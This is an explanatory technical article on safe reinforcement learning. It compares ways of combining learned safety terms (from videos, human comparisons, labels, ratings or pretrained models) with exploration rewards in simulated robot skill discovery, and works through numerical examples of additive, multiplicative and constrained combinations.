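# Combining Learned Safety Constraints with Intrinsic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

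## Exploration rewards, safety terms and why they conflict

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Some programs earn reward just for exploring, either by reaching unfamiliar situations or by developing many different ways to move. Such exploration has produced simulated robots that travel in every direction, although nobody designed a reward for walking or running. It has also produced robots that roll, flip over and enter areas their designers had marked as hazardous. One remedy is to learn a safety term from videos, human preferences, labels or a pretrained model, and combine it with the exploration reward. How the two are combined matters as much as how the safety term is learned, because the same term can lead to quite different behaviour depending on whether a designer adds it to the reward, multiplies the reward by it or turns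 it into a limit.

### Reward, return and novelty

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state s (for a legged robot, its position and joint angles, or a camera image). The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent picks actions using its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

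The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the total reward over many steps. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives the two usual definitions. Over an episode of fixed length, the return is the sum of the rewards. Over an endless run, a designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, which keeps the sum finite and makes early reward worth more than late reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. J(π) is the average return of a policy π, and the best policy has the highest J.

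A task reward comes from the environment or the designer for doing a particular job, and it is often sparse. Achiam gives the example of a household robot that sets a table. Checking whether the table is set is easy, but scoring each movement along the way is not, so the natural reward is zero until the table is set. An agent that starts by acting at random may never set the table, and then it has no reward to learn from. An intrinsic reward provides a learning signal in the meantime. The agent computes it itself, for novelty or diversity, regardless of the task.

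The simplest case is a novelty bonus. The agent counts its visits n(s) to each state and receives 1/√n(s), so that the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual way to join such a bonus to a task reward:

r_t = e_t + β · i_t

Here e_t is the task reward, i_t the intrinsic reward and β a positive scaling factor. Counting fails when states are camera images, because the agent almost never sees the same image twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the count with a prediction error. One neural network learns to predict the output of a second network that is random and fixed. The first network predicts badly in situations unlike those the agent has met, and the agent receives the error as its bonus.

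A novelty bonus takes no account of harm and may even draw the agent towards it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues saw the bonus spike when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull and passing between laser gates. They tentatively suggest that dangerous states keep looking new because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. They observed this behaviour while watching the agent play but did not measure the effect. The incentives in their set-up are consistent with it, though, because the intrinsic return continued past "game over". An agent that died lost only the time it needed to play its way back, not any future novelty.

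### Skill discovery and the METRA reward

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) defines unsupervised skill discovery as the problem of acquiring useful behaviours without task rewards. The usual method trains a single policy π(a|s,z), in which each value of the extra input z selects one behaviour, or skill. The training program draws z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. A second controller can later solve tasks by choosing which skill to run.

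Many skill discovery methods reward skills that are easy to tell apart. A second network guesses the skill z from the state, and the agent earns reward when the guess is good. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* that minor differences are enough to earn the full reward, as long as the network can detect them. A robot could earn it by standing still in a slightly different pose for each z.

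Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, pay for distance instead. Their method learns a function φ that maps each state to a point in a small space with as many dimensions as z. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The dot product measures how far the step carried the agent in the direction z. A step along z earns a positive reward, a step against z a negative one, and a step at right angles to z nothing. Training adjusts φ and the policy together, both so as to raise this number, and that creates a loophole: φ could simply stretch its scale and raise the reward with no change in behaviour. METRA therefore limits how far φ may move in one step (in practice through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself):

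‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of adjacent states

Since z has length 1 for these continuous skills, the reward for each step is at most 1. An episode with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lasts 200 steps, so its undiscounted reward is at most 200. The robot reaches this limit only if every step moves it the maximum distance in φ, straight along z.

The limit also determines what φ represents. By chaining single steps together, Park and colleagues prove that the distance between two states in φ's space never exceeds the smallest number of steps from one to the other. The training objective is therefore highest when φ's few dimensions encode whatever takes longest to change. For a legged robot, that is location, because crossing the floor takes many steps while a joint can swing from one extreme to the other in a moment. With a two-dimensional z, φ learned the robot's x-y position, for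 Ant from its numerical state and for a simulated humanoid from camera images alone.

Now add up the rewards of a whole episode without discounting:

Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z

Every intermediate point appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last states remain. The route between them therefore doesn't affect the total, and a loop that ends where it began earns exactly zero. Rho and colleagues ran into this when they tried to use METRA for repetitive motions. If the state describes only the body's pose, a walking cycle ends in nearly the pose it started from, and its METRA reward collapses to zero. Adding the robot's global coordinates to the state did not help, because φ then captured the coordinates and little of the motion.

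METRA trains with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so the cancellation is only approximate. One full step out and one back earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Ten steps out and ten back earn about 0.91, while twenty steps straight ahead earn about 18.2. Taking the ten backward steps first earns about −0.91. Under the plain METRA reward, the agent therefore earns almost nothing from loops and far more from moving away from its starting point.

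### Why such a reward takes no account of danger

The METRA reward depends on two points in φ's space and a direction. It contains no term for the kind of place the robot has reached or for what happens to it on the way.

A robot that rolls earns the same reward as one that runs if both cover the same distance in φ. If rolling is faster or easier to learn, the agent will roll. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) observes that rewards of this family bias skills towards where to go and do not address how to behave, and that METRA in particular strongly favours fast movement. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a simulated quadruped trained with METRA moved mainly by rolling. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025), a simulated cheetah flipped over in most of its test episodes. Such movements could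 damage a real robot, but in the simulator the agent loses only time. METRA's designers wanted to use no prior knowledge, and they also did without early termination, a common rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, so that it forfeits all the reward still to come.

A reward for distance also does not distinguish hazardous areas from safe ones. Kim and colleagues designated the left side of an environment as hazardous and the right side as safe, and the METRA agent spread out over both, because a skill whose z points left can earn reward only by going left. They measured safe state coverage, the number of distinct safe places the agent visits minus the number of distinct hazardous ones. A score near 0 is ambiguous, because an agent that visits 40 safe places and 40 hazardous ones scores 0, and an agent that never moves scores about the same.

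That second agent shows why the conflict is hard to resolve. A safety term is any learned quantity that rates how safe or desirable a state, a step or a whole trajectory is. It is called a safety score if it runs from 0 (undesirable) to 1 (desirable). The safety term has to discourage the agent from entering the left side. But if it is weighted too heavily, or in the wrong way, it discourages all movement, and the robot stays safe by standing still but learns nothing.

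### Safety as a limit on cost

The standard way to state such a requirement in safe reinforcement learning is a constrained Markov decision process. Achiam and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) both base their treatment of the field on it. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. The constrained version adds a cost function C and a limit d. The cost is positive when something unsafe happens, for instance 1 for every step the robot spends in a hazard area. J_C(π) is the total cost that policy π incurs on average, and the agent may choose only among policies with J_C(π) ≤ d. If d is 25, the robot may spend up to 25 steps per episode in the hazard area on average, and it gains nothing by reducing that average further.

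Achiam prefers a limit to a fixed penalty inside the reward because nobody can tell before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. He adds that a fixed penalty can produce a safe policy by the end of training and still allow plenty of harm along the way. With a limit, the designer must still define what counts as unsafe, and Achiam grants that critics see this as the same problem moved to another place. He answers that the techniques used to learn rewards from human data can also learn costs. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, a 2025 paper on skill discovery with a real robot, users define a set of safe states by hand, and every skill must keep its expected cost at or below zero.

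### A robot between two areas

In a simple example, a robot moves on a floor with two adjacent areas, a safe one with a safety score of 0.9 and a hazardous one with a score of 0.1. Each step gets the score of the area where it ends. The robot is assigned a direction parallel to the boundary between the areas. It earns +1 for each step in that direction, −1 for each step against it, and 0 for a sideways step across the boundary. This is a simplified version of the METRA reward, where φ is the robot's position, z is the assigned direction and every step has the maximum length.

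The robot earns 10 for taking ten steps forward in either the safe area or the hazard area. It earns 0 for a loop of ten steps forward through one area, a step across, ten steps back through the other and a step across again, whichever area comes first. So far the robot has no reason to prefer either area, but it would have a reason to enter the hazard if its assigned direction pointed across the boundary.

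Write r for the intrinsic or task reward of a step and f(s′) for the safety score of the state it reaches. An additive combination pays the robot a bonus for safety on top of its other reward, with a weight w that the designer chooses:

r_total = r + w · f(s′)

A multiplicative combination scales the reward itself by the safety score, so that the same step is worth less in a dangerous place:

r_total = f(s′) · r

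A constrained combination leaves the reward as it is and rules out every policy whose expected total cost exceeds the limit:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

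## How the safety term is learned

All three formulas take the safety score f or the cost C as given, but the designer may not know how to write one down for behaviour like rolling or a risky overtaking manoeuvre. Researchers therefore ask people to judge examples and fit a function to their judgements, or they use a model that has already learned to judge images or write code. A recurring difficulty is that people judge stretches of behaviour, such as a video or a segment of 25 steps, while the agent needs a number for every step. The methods differ in how they divide a judgement among the steps. They also produce numbers with different ranges and signs, which limits how a designer can use them.

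### A classifier trained on videos

Kim and colleagues call their method DoDont. They collect a few videos of wanted behaviour ("do") and a few of unwanted behaviour ("don't"), and cut each into pairs of neighbouring frames (s, s′). Every pair from a "do" video gets the label y = 1 and every pair from a "don't" video gets y = 0. A neural network p(s, s′) then learns to tell from which kind of video a pair comes, by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs:

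L = −[ y · log p(s, s′) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(s, s′)) ]

For a "do" pair, the loss is 0.11 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. A pair of frames shows movement, which a single frame does not. This matters when the "do" videos show a robot going right and the "don't" videos show it going left, as in the test with a hazardous left side.

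The label applies to the whole video, so it doesn't fit every pair in it. For example, a robot standing at its starting point looks much the same in both kinds of video. The loss for a pair is lowest when the output equals the share of the pair's appearances that come from "do" videos, which is 0.5 if the pair occurs equally often in both kinds.

Four "do" and four "don't" videos were enough for the locomotion experiments. With one of each, a simulated quadruped still learned to run in several directions, although the "do" video showed only one. But the "do" videos took more work than their number suggests, because Kim and colleagues first trained an expert agent on the true task reward for more than 2 million steps and then recorded it. The "don't" videos came from an existing dataset of mostly random behaviour. A designer who has no task reward would have to film the desired behaviour some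 other way, and Kim and colleagues list the need for videos from the agent's own environment as a limitation.

Kim and colleagues also describe the range of the output p inconsistently. The loss contains log p and log(1 − p), so p must lie strictly between 0 and 1. They also treat p as a probability in one variant of the method, where they replace every output below 0.5 with 0.5. Yet they say in the appendix that they bound the output with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The two descriptions are compatible if another function converts the tanh value into a probability, but the paper does not mention one. If that function is the usual sigmoid, the score can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so the worst step still gets more than a third of the best step's score. If it simply shifts and rescales the tanh value, the score can range from 0 to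 1. If the agent received the raw tanh value, some steps would have negative scores, and multiplying by those would reverse the exploration reward.

### Comparing behaviours and naming them

A designer has to choose the videos before training, and so cannot include behaviour that nobody foresaw. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, put a person into the training loop instead. Their method, HaSD, shows this person two short segments of the agent's own behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that the person's choices follow an unknown reward r̂(s, a) for each step, and fits that reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two segments, the model gives

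P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers segment 1 is about 88%. With equal totals, it is 50%. Training adjusts r̂ to minimise −log P for the segment the person chose. Nobody labels which step made a segment better, so the network has to learn this from many comparisons in which the same kind of step appears alongside different steps.

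The formula depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. Adding 10 to the reward of every step raises both totals by 250 in segments of 25 steps and leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies. A safe step might get 6 and an unsafe one 4, or they might get −4 and −6, and both versions explain the person's choices equally well, so a positive value does not mean "safe". Hussonnois and colleagues also state no bound on r̂. Kim and colleagues took DoDont's tanh from PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning rewards from preferences, where a negative output does no harm.

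HaSD needs far more comparisons than DoDont needs videos. The paper's settings give 1,280 comparisons for a two-dimensional navigation task (ten sessions of 128) and 2,800 for simulated robots (ten sessions of 280). In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using a hand-written reward. In the navigation task, this reward grew with the distance from the start and the length of the last step, and fell by 1 in a hazard area. The learned term therefore rewards travel as well as safety. When Hussonnois and colleagues cut the number of comparisons to 40, alignment fell to about the level of LSD, a method related to METRA that uses no human information.

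The authors also tried real judgements, making 1,400 comparisons in one hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to answer the questions during skill discovery. The resulting skills were similar to those trained with the hand-written reward, but noisier. Judging was probably faster than it would usually be, because the judges knew the task and saw each segment as a still picture of a path on a flat map. Judging whether a four-legged robot moves safely would take longer.

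Comparisons also become less useful when a designer wants several kinds of behaviour at once. Asking which of two segments shows better running yields little information if neither shows any running. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) proves that the chance of an informative comparison shrinks in proportion to 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of categories of behaviour. In the paper's alternative, SRSD, a person labels a segment with one of several relevant categories, such as running or jumping, or as "irrelevant". The chance that such a label is informative does not shrink as categories are added. In a navigation task with 2 to 16 target sectors, HaSD's coverage was clearly worse with four or more sectors, while SRSD still covered them evenly.

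SRSD gives each step a score for every category, adds up the scores over the segment and turns the totals into probabilities. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with competing categories in place of competing segments, and a cross-entropy loss again fits the scores. Each skill z has an assigned category c, and the agent receives

r_rel = log p(c | s, a)

This reward is never positive because it is the logarithm of a probability p, which is at most 1. A step that fits its category with probability 0.9 receives −0.11, one with probability 0.1 receives −2.30, and a perfect fit receives 0. Using p itself as the reward would give a score between 0 and 1.

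The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels. In a test with real people, Hussonnois and colleagues gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes and obtained similar skills, although 30% of their labels differed from the simulated ones. The results depend heavily on which segments the person labels. With random selection, only 15% of the labels for a simulated quadruped and 2% for a one-legged hopper fell into a relevant category. The researchers therefore had the partly trained predictor select segments it rated as relevant, which raised the share above 50% for every robot. The designer decides what counts as relevant, and relevant behavior need not be safe. For example, the simulated cheetah learned to do backflips, the sort of movement that other researchers use a safety term to prevent.

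### Spreading a few labels to nearby states

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, get by with far fewer labels because they train no separate network for the safety term. A person sees single segments of 20 steps and rates each as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). All 20 states receive the rating of their segment. For any other state s, COLLIE looks up the nearest bad, neutral and good states in the space of φ, the map that METRA learns anyway. With d₀, d₁ and d₂ as the distances to these three states, the weight of s is

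w(s) = (0 · e^(−d₀) + 1 · e^(−d₁) + 2 · e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

The weight is an average of the ratings 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good), in which nearer labels count for more. If the nearest bad state is at distance 3, the nearest neutral one at 1 and the nearest good one at 2, the weight is 1.15. If all three distances are equal, the weight is 1, and multiplying by it changes nothing. The weight lies between 0 and 2, and halving it would give a safety score in the usual sense, between 0 and 1.

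The weight changes gradually between good and bad states. For example, a state rated bad has a weight of 0.42 if a neutral state is at distance 1 and a good one is at distance 2. The weight is well above zero because METRA limits the change in φ to at most 1 per step and the other labelled states are only a step or two away. Deep inside a hazard area, ten or more units from any state labelled neutral or good, the weight is practically zero.

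Luan and colleagues measure distance in φ's space because states with similar coordinates can differ in desirability, such as a robot standing and a robot fallen over at the same spot. φ places states close together when the agent can get from one to the other in a few steps, and successive states should usually get the same rating. This argument is plausible for places but weaker for postures, since φ mostly encodes location. It also fails at the edge of a hazard, where one step separates a good state from a bad one.

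Luan and colleagues tested a version that constrains φ by the straight-line distance between raw states. In a task where Ant should stay in the north, safe state coverage fell from 1,333 to 658. This version also changes the exploration reward, so worse labels may not fully explain the drop. Luan and colleagues also prove that the method, used as a classifier, makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. The proof assumes unlimited labels, so the bound may not hold with only 40.

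Most of the experiments used only 40 labels (100 when the robot saw only camera images), and the results were still good. Ant's safe state coverage in the north task was 801 with 10 labels, 1,036 with 20 and 1,333 with 40. The spread between runs shrank from 654 to 129, so some runs with very few labels must have done very badly. In another task, where Ant should stay inside a circle, real people gave 40 labels in each of five runs. Coverage averaged 361, compared with 362 with simulated labels.

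Here too, coverage depended on which segments were labelled. COLLIE selects segments unlike any already labelled, which raised coverage from 634 with random selection to 1,149 in a task with four hazardous holes. For comparison, Luan and colleagues trained a DoDont-style classifier on data from the agent's own exploration, without expert videos. It nearly matched COLLIE in the north task (1,307) but failed in the circle task (−428). They attribute this failure to the instability of a network trained on so little data.

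Forty comparisons were too few for HaSD, while SRSD with 40 labels still beat a method without human feedback, and 40 ratings were enough for COLLIE. These results don't support ranking the three kinds of human feedback, because the tasks and the underlying exploration methods differed. Ratings and labels do have the clear advantage of describing the segment itself, whereas a comparison records only which of two segments is better, even when both are bad.

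### Scores from pretrained models

Yang and colleagues do without labels. Their method, FoG, obtains the score in one of two ways, depending on what the agent observes.

If the state is a list of numbers, FoG computes its score with a short program that ChatGPT or Claude writes from a description of the task and the meaning of each number. The score is 1 for desirable states and a smaller number α, usually 0, for the others. For the simulated cheetah, the program checks whether the angle of the robot's front tip exceeds 90 degrees. For Ant, it checks whether the y-coordinate is above zero, which means north. A designer should read such a program before using it. The cheetah program returns 1 when the robot has flipped over, because the prompt specified that, so the designer has to swap the values before using it as a safety score.

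If the state is a camera image, FoG uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The designer writes one sentence describing desirable behaviour, such as "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally", and one describing undesirable behaviour, such as "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". CLIP converts the image and both sentences into vectors, and FoG compares the image with each sentence by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score is 1 if the image is more similar to the desirable sentence, and α otherwise. To mark a hazardous area, Yang and colleagues described the colour of the floor there, since nothing else in the image showed where the robot was.

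They also tried a graded score:

f(s) = e^(c₁) / (e^(c₁) + e^(c₂))

Here c₁ and c₂ are the similarities to the desirable and the undesirable sentence. This score worked poorly, perhaps because it varies too little. Similarities of 0.25 and 0.20 give a score of 0.51, and swapping them gives 0.49, a difference that would hardly affect the agent. The binary score turns the same small gap into 1 or 0, which gives a clear signal, but an equally strong one when the score is wrong.

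A person only has to write a prompt or two sentences, and no network needs training. However, FoG runs about 1.5 times slower than METRA, even though in most experiments it evaluates only every second image. The score is computed from one state at a time, so it can be used to detect that a robot is lying on its back, but not whether it got there by a careful or a violent movement.

### Inferring a cost from safety feedback

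For a constraint, the designer needs a cost whose total has a clear meaning, such as the number of unsafe steps. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method for learning such a cost when the reward and the limit are known but the cost is not. In self-driving, for instance, travel time is easy to measure but aggressive driving is hard to define. An evaluator views a whole trajectory, then labels each segment safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues prefer this rule to a count or an overall impression because people apply it more consistently.

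Under this rule, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Fitting that product directly works badly for long segments. If a network considers each of 100 steps safe with probability 0.95, the product is 0.006, and as it approaches zero the training signal becomes unstable. RLSF therefore gives each step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier with the cross-entropy loss. The best output for a step is then

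p_safe = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often that step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The cost is 1 if p_safe is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

DoDont's classifier has the same optimum, but the strict rule also prevents the learned cost from being too low. An unsafe step can never occur in a safe segment, so its p_safe is 0 and its cost is correctly 1. The only possible error is to give a safe step too high a cost. For example, if a harmless step just before a hazard occurs 10 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, its p_safe is 0.25 and it gets a cost of 1. Because the learned cost is never too low, a policy that keeps it within the limit also keeps the true cost within the limit. This guarantee requires that the feedback covers every state, the evaluator makes no mistakes and the classifier reaches its optimum. The overestimates make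 the policy more cautious near hazards. Shorter segments reduce them, but they are certain to disappear only if the evaluator labels every step, which is the work that RLSF is meant to save.

To further reduce the feedback it needs, RLSF shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough states that are new to the feedback data. These queries become rarer as the agent's behavior stabilizes. Chirra and colleagues report nearly the same performance as with the true cost function in simulated driving and in the robot tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. They could also reuse a learned cost to train an agent with a different body without new feedback.

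Other researchers infer the cost from demonstrations by experts who follow the rules. Suppose a driver always goes around a square although crossing it would be faster. If the reward depends on travel time alone, the detour makes sense only if crossing carries a cost. This method needs no labels, but someone has to demonstrate the task, which Chirra and colleagues point out is hard when, for example, a robot arm is built differently from a human one. Demonstrations also don't show whether the places an expert never visits are forbidden or merely useless.

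### Range, sign and timing

If the safety term multiplies the intrinsic reward, it should not be negative, and a value of zero should mean "worthless". A reward learned from preferences therefore needs rescaling first if its zero point is arbitrary. If the safety term is added to the intrinsic reward, it can be positive or negative. If safety is a constraint, 1 minus a safety score can serve as the cost.

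When the safety term is learned also matters. DoDont trains its classifier before exploration and then freezes it, so the agent has guidance from the first step but may later reach situations unlike any in the videos. Methods that collect human feedback during training let people judge what the agent actually does, but only after it has done it. HaSD explores for 30,000 steps in the navigation task, and 150,000 with the simulated robots, before collecting any feedback. COLLIE first trains for 2,000 rounds, which is 3.2 million steps for Ant.

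| Method | Human input | Range of the term | Sign | Time of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoDont | usually 4 "do" and 4 "don't" videos | 0 to 1 by definition, but the appendix mentions tanh (−1 to 1) | not negative if it is a probability | before exploration, then frozen |
| HaSD | 1,280 or 2,800 comparisons, mostly simulated | no stated bound, arbitrary zero | either | during exploration |
| SRSD | 1,400 category labels, mostly simulated | no lower bound, at most 0 | never positive | during exploration |
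| COLLIE | 40 or 100 rated segments | between 0 and 2 | positive | during exploration |
| FoG | a prompt or two sentences | 1 or α, with α from 0 to below 1 | never negative | before exploration, no training of its own |
| RLSF | safe or unsafe labels for segments of new trajectories | 0 or 1, where 1 means unsafe | never negative | during training, between rounds |

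## Adding the safety term to the exploration reward

In the additive combination r + w · f(s′), the weight w determines how much exploration reward r makes up for a given drop in the safety score f. Addition is easy to implement and works with any safety term, positive or negative. But the right weight depends on the size of the exploration reward, which the designer often doesn't know in advance and which may change during training.

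### The weight as an exchange rate

Consider again the robot on the floor with two areas, where the safe area has a score of 0.9 and the hazard area a score of 0.1. This time the robot stands at the boundary and its assigned direction points into the hazard. A step into the hazard pays 1 + 0.1w. Standing still on safe ground pays 0.9w, because the robot earns no exploration reward but keeps the high score. The two options are equally good when

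1 + 0.1w = 0.9w, which gives w = 1.25

With w = 1, the total reward is 1.1 for entering and 0.9 for staying, so the robot enters. With w = 2, the totals are 1.2 and 1.8, so it stays. The robot stays when w exceeds the exploration reward divided by the difference in score, here 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the exploration reward triples, this threshold rises to 3.75, and a robot with w = 2 enters the hazard even though the hazard has not changed.

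If the safety score is 0.9 throughout the safe area, a step in the assigned direction gives a reward of 1 + 0.9w, which is 1 more than standing still, so even a very large weight doesn't discourage exploration there. However, a learned score is rarely uniform. If the robot stands on ground with a score of 0.90 and the safe ground ahead has a score of 0.88, walking on reduces the safety term by 0.02w per step, and the robot stops moving once w exceeds 50. In this example, the designer needs a weight between 1.25 and 50, and the range narrows as the score varies more across safe ground.

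The threshold of 1.25 also holds only if the hazard extends as far as the robot can walk. Suppose the hazard is a strip ten steps wide with safe ground behind it, and the robot has 50 steps left. If the robot crosses, it receives 50 in exploration reward and loses 0.8w on each of the ten steps in the strip, so crossing gives a net gain whenever w is below 6.25. A weight of 2 therefore keeps the robot out of a large hazard area but not a narrow one. Crossing may be acceptable if the strip is rough ground, but not if it is a road with traffic.

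### When the rewards change size

A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent explores, and the threshold shrinks with it. Suppose the bonus is 1/√n(s) for the nth visit to a state and the weight is 0.25. Familiar safe states have almost no bonus left, so entering a hazardous state earns more reward than staying in a safe one as long as the hazardous state's bonus exceeds 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2. The bonus falls to 0.2 at the 25th visit, so the agent has an incentive to enter each hazardous state about two dozen times. After that it stays away, and a test of the trained agent would not reveal the earlier visits.

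A weight slightly above 1.25 would deter even the first visit. But once the bonuses have dropped to 0.1, a difference of 0.08 in the safety score outweighs them, and the agent may stop exploring safe areas too. The METRA reward tends to grow instead, because φ and the policy both learn to increase it, so a weight that seems sufficient early in training may be too small later.

The scale of the safety term can also drift. When the comparisons used to train a reward model are perfectly consistent, larger outputs keep improving its fit, because larger differences between outputs make its predictions more confident. Unless the outputs are bounded, a fixed weight gives the safety term more and more influence.

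Adding a constant to the safety term does not change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. A constant c adds wc to the reward at every step, where w is the safety term's weight, so every policy gains the same total. HaSD can use a reward with an arbitrary zero point because its navigation episodes always last 75 steps.

If episodes can end early, the constant affects whether the agent benefits from continuing. For example, if entering the hazard ends the episode, w is 2 and 100 steps remain, the robot earns 180 by standing still and 1.2 by stepping into the hazard. Subtracting 1 from both scores gives safe ground −0.1 and the hazard −0.9. Standing still then earns −20 and stepping into the hazard earns −0.8, so the robot does better by ending the episode in the hazard, even though the difference between the two scores hasn't changed.

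The standard rewards for Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, three common simulated tasks, include such a constant: an "alive bonus" for every step. The episode ends when the robot falls. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed this bonus for their safety experiments because it implicitly encodes the safety objective. SRSD's relevance reward has the opposite effect. It is never positive, so an agent that could end its episodes early would avoid further losses by doing so.

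### HaSD: one weight or a choice of weights

HaSD uses plain addition. Hussonnois and colleagues call the weight α and define the reward for a step as

r_HaSD = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z + α · r̂(s, a)

HaSD's reward has two parts. The first is LSD's exploration reward, which has the same form as METRA's but limits φ by the straight-line distance between states. The second is a reward learned from human comparisons, weighted by α. All HaSD experiments used α = 0.2 after an initial period with α = 0. Hussonnois and colleagues advise keeping α positive because a negative α produces skills that people dislike.

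Finding a good α by trial and error would take many training runs, each with its own human feedback. A second version, α-HaSD, therefore trains one policy π(a|s,z,α) for several weights. At the start of each episode, the program draws α from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, gives it to the policy as an extra input and uses it in the reward. After training, a user can set α without giving more feedback. With α = 0, the skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, and coverage shrank as α rose. The policy also worked for weights between the trained values, such as 0.4, but not for weights outside that range.

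With α-HaSD, the user still has to choose how to weigh safety against exploration, but can look at the resulting behaviour first. However, the agent must also practise skills that ignore safety, since α is 0 in about a fifth of its episodes. This would be a problem on a real robot, though it hardly matters in a simulator.

Hussonnois and colleagues tested the finished skills in a round room with four hazard areas. A second controller picked a skill at every step to reach a random goal outside the hazards. It received a reward only at the goal and no information about the hazards, so any avoidance of them had to come from the skills. The table shows the averages over 1,000 goals and nine runs. DIAYN is an older method that rewards skills for being easy to tell apart. SMERL adds diversity only to behaviour that already earns a high reward.

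| Method | Human information | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | none | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| HaSD | comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL | full hand-written reward | 75.6% | 9.49 |
| SMERL with preferences | comparisons | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| DIAYN | none | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Compared with LSD, HaSD reduced the cost by 44% and reached only one percentage point fewer goals. SMERL with preferences reduced the cost by 68% but missed almost a third of the goals. Hussonnois and colleagues put HaSD first by adding each method's ranks for goals and cost. The summed ranks ignore the size of the differences, and a designer who considers every hazard contact serious might prefer SMERL with preferences.

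HaSD's cost is also far from zero, possibly because the hand-written reward used to simulate the comparisons also favours distance. A path through a hazard could still win a comparison if it led far enough. For the simulated robots of Safety Gymnasium, Hussonnois and colleagues raised the hazard penalty from 1 to 100 and added a penalty of 10 for passing through a wall. Learning the safety term from comparisons does not remove the weighting problem if the person comparing paths also weighs distance against danger.

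The tests in Safety Gymnasium used five robots in a square room with four hazards. For Point and Racecar, the results resembled those in the round room. With Car and the four-legged Doggo and Ant, LSD failed to learn useful skills. These robots incurred little cost because they covered little ground, so their low cost is not evidence that LSD is safe. HaSD relied mostly on the preference reward for them. If the agent cannot learn to earn the exploration reward, the safety term dominates learning even at a weight of 0.2. The robots had a reason to move only because the preference reward also favoured distance from the start. If it had rated only hazards, standing still would have been one of the best policies.

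### A weight that grows with the number of labels

SRSD, the method in which people name behaviours instead of comparing them, adds three rewards:

r_SRSD = r_exp + r_div + w_t · r_rel

The exploration reward r_exp is high for behaviour unlike what the agent has done before. The diversity reward r_div is high when a network can match the robot's movement to its skill z. The relevance reward r_rel is high when a step fits its assigned category. Hussonnois and colleagues set the weight w_t to 0 at first and then to the share of the label budget they have used. With sessions of 140 labels and a budget of 1,400, each session raises w_t by 0.1 until it reaches 1.

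These steps change the agent's incentives considerably. In the paper's settings, the diversity reward r_div lies between −2 and 2. A step that fits its category with probability 0.9 gets a relevance reward of −0.11, and one with probability 0.01 gets −4.61. At full weight, this difference of 4.5 exceeds the range of r_div. After the first session, the weighted difference is only 0.45, so a more distinctive skill can easily make up for it.

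A low initial weight makes sense because a predictor trained on 140 labels makes many mistakes. However, the schedule depends only on the number of labels. The weight rises to 1 even if 0.3 would have been enough, and it stays there even if the agent still behaves in irrelevant ways. Making the weight adjust to the agent's behaviour requires a constraint.

In tests on four simulated robots, SRSD and HaSD each used 1,400 pieces of simulated feedback. Hussonnois and colleagues estimated how likely SRSD was to beat each of the other methods on a randomly chosen task. Before further training on the task, SRSD's average chance of beating HaSD was above one half, but not significantly, whether they tested a random skill or the best of several. After 96,000 further training steps, its chance was significantly above one half.

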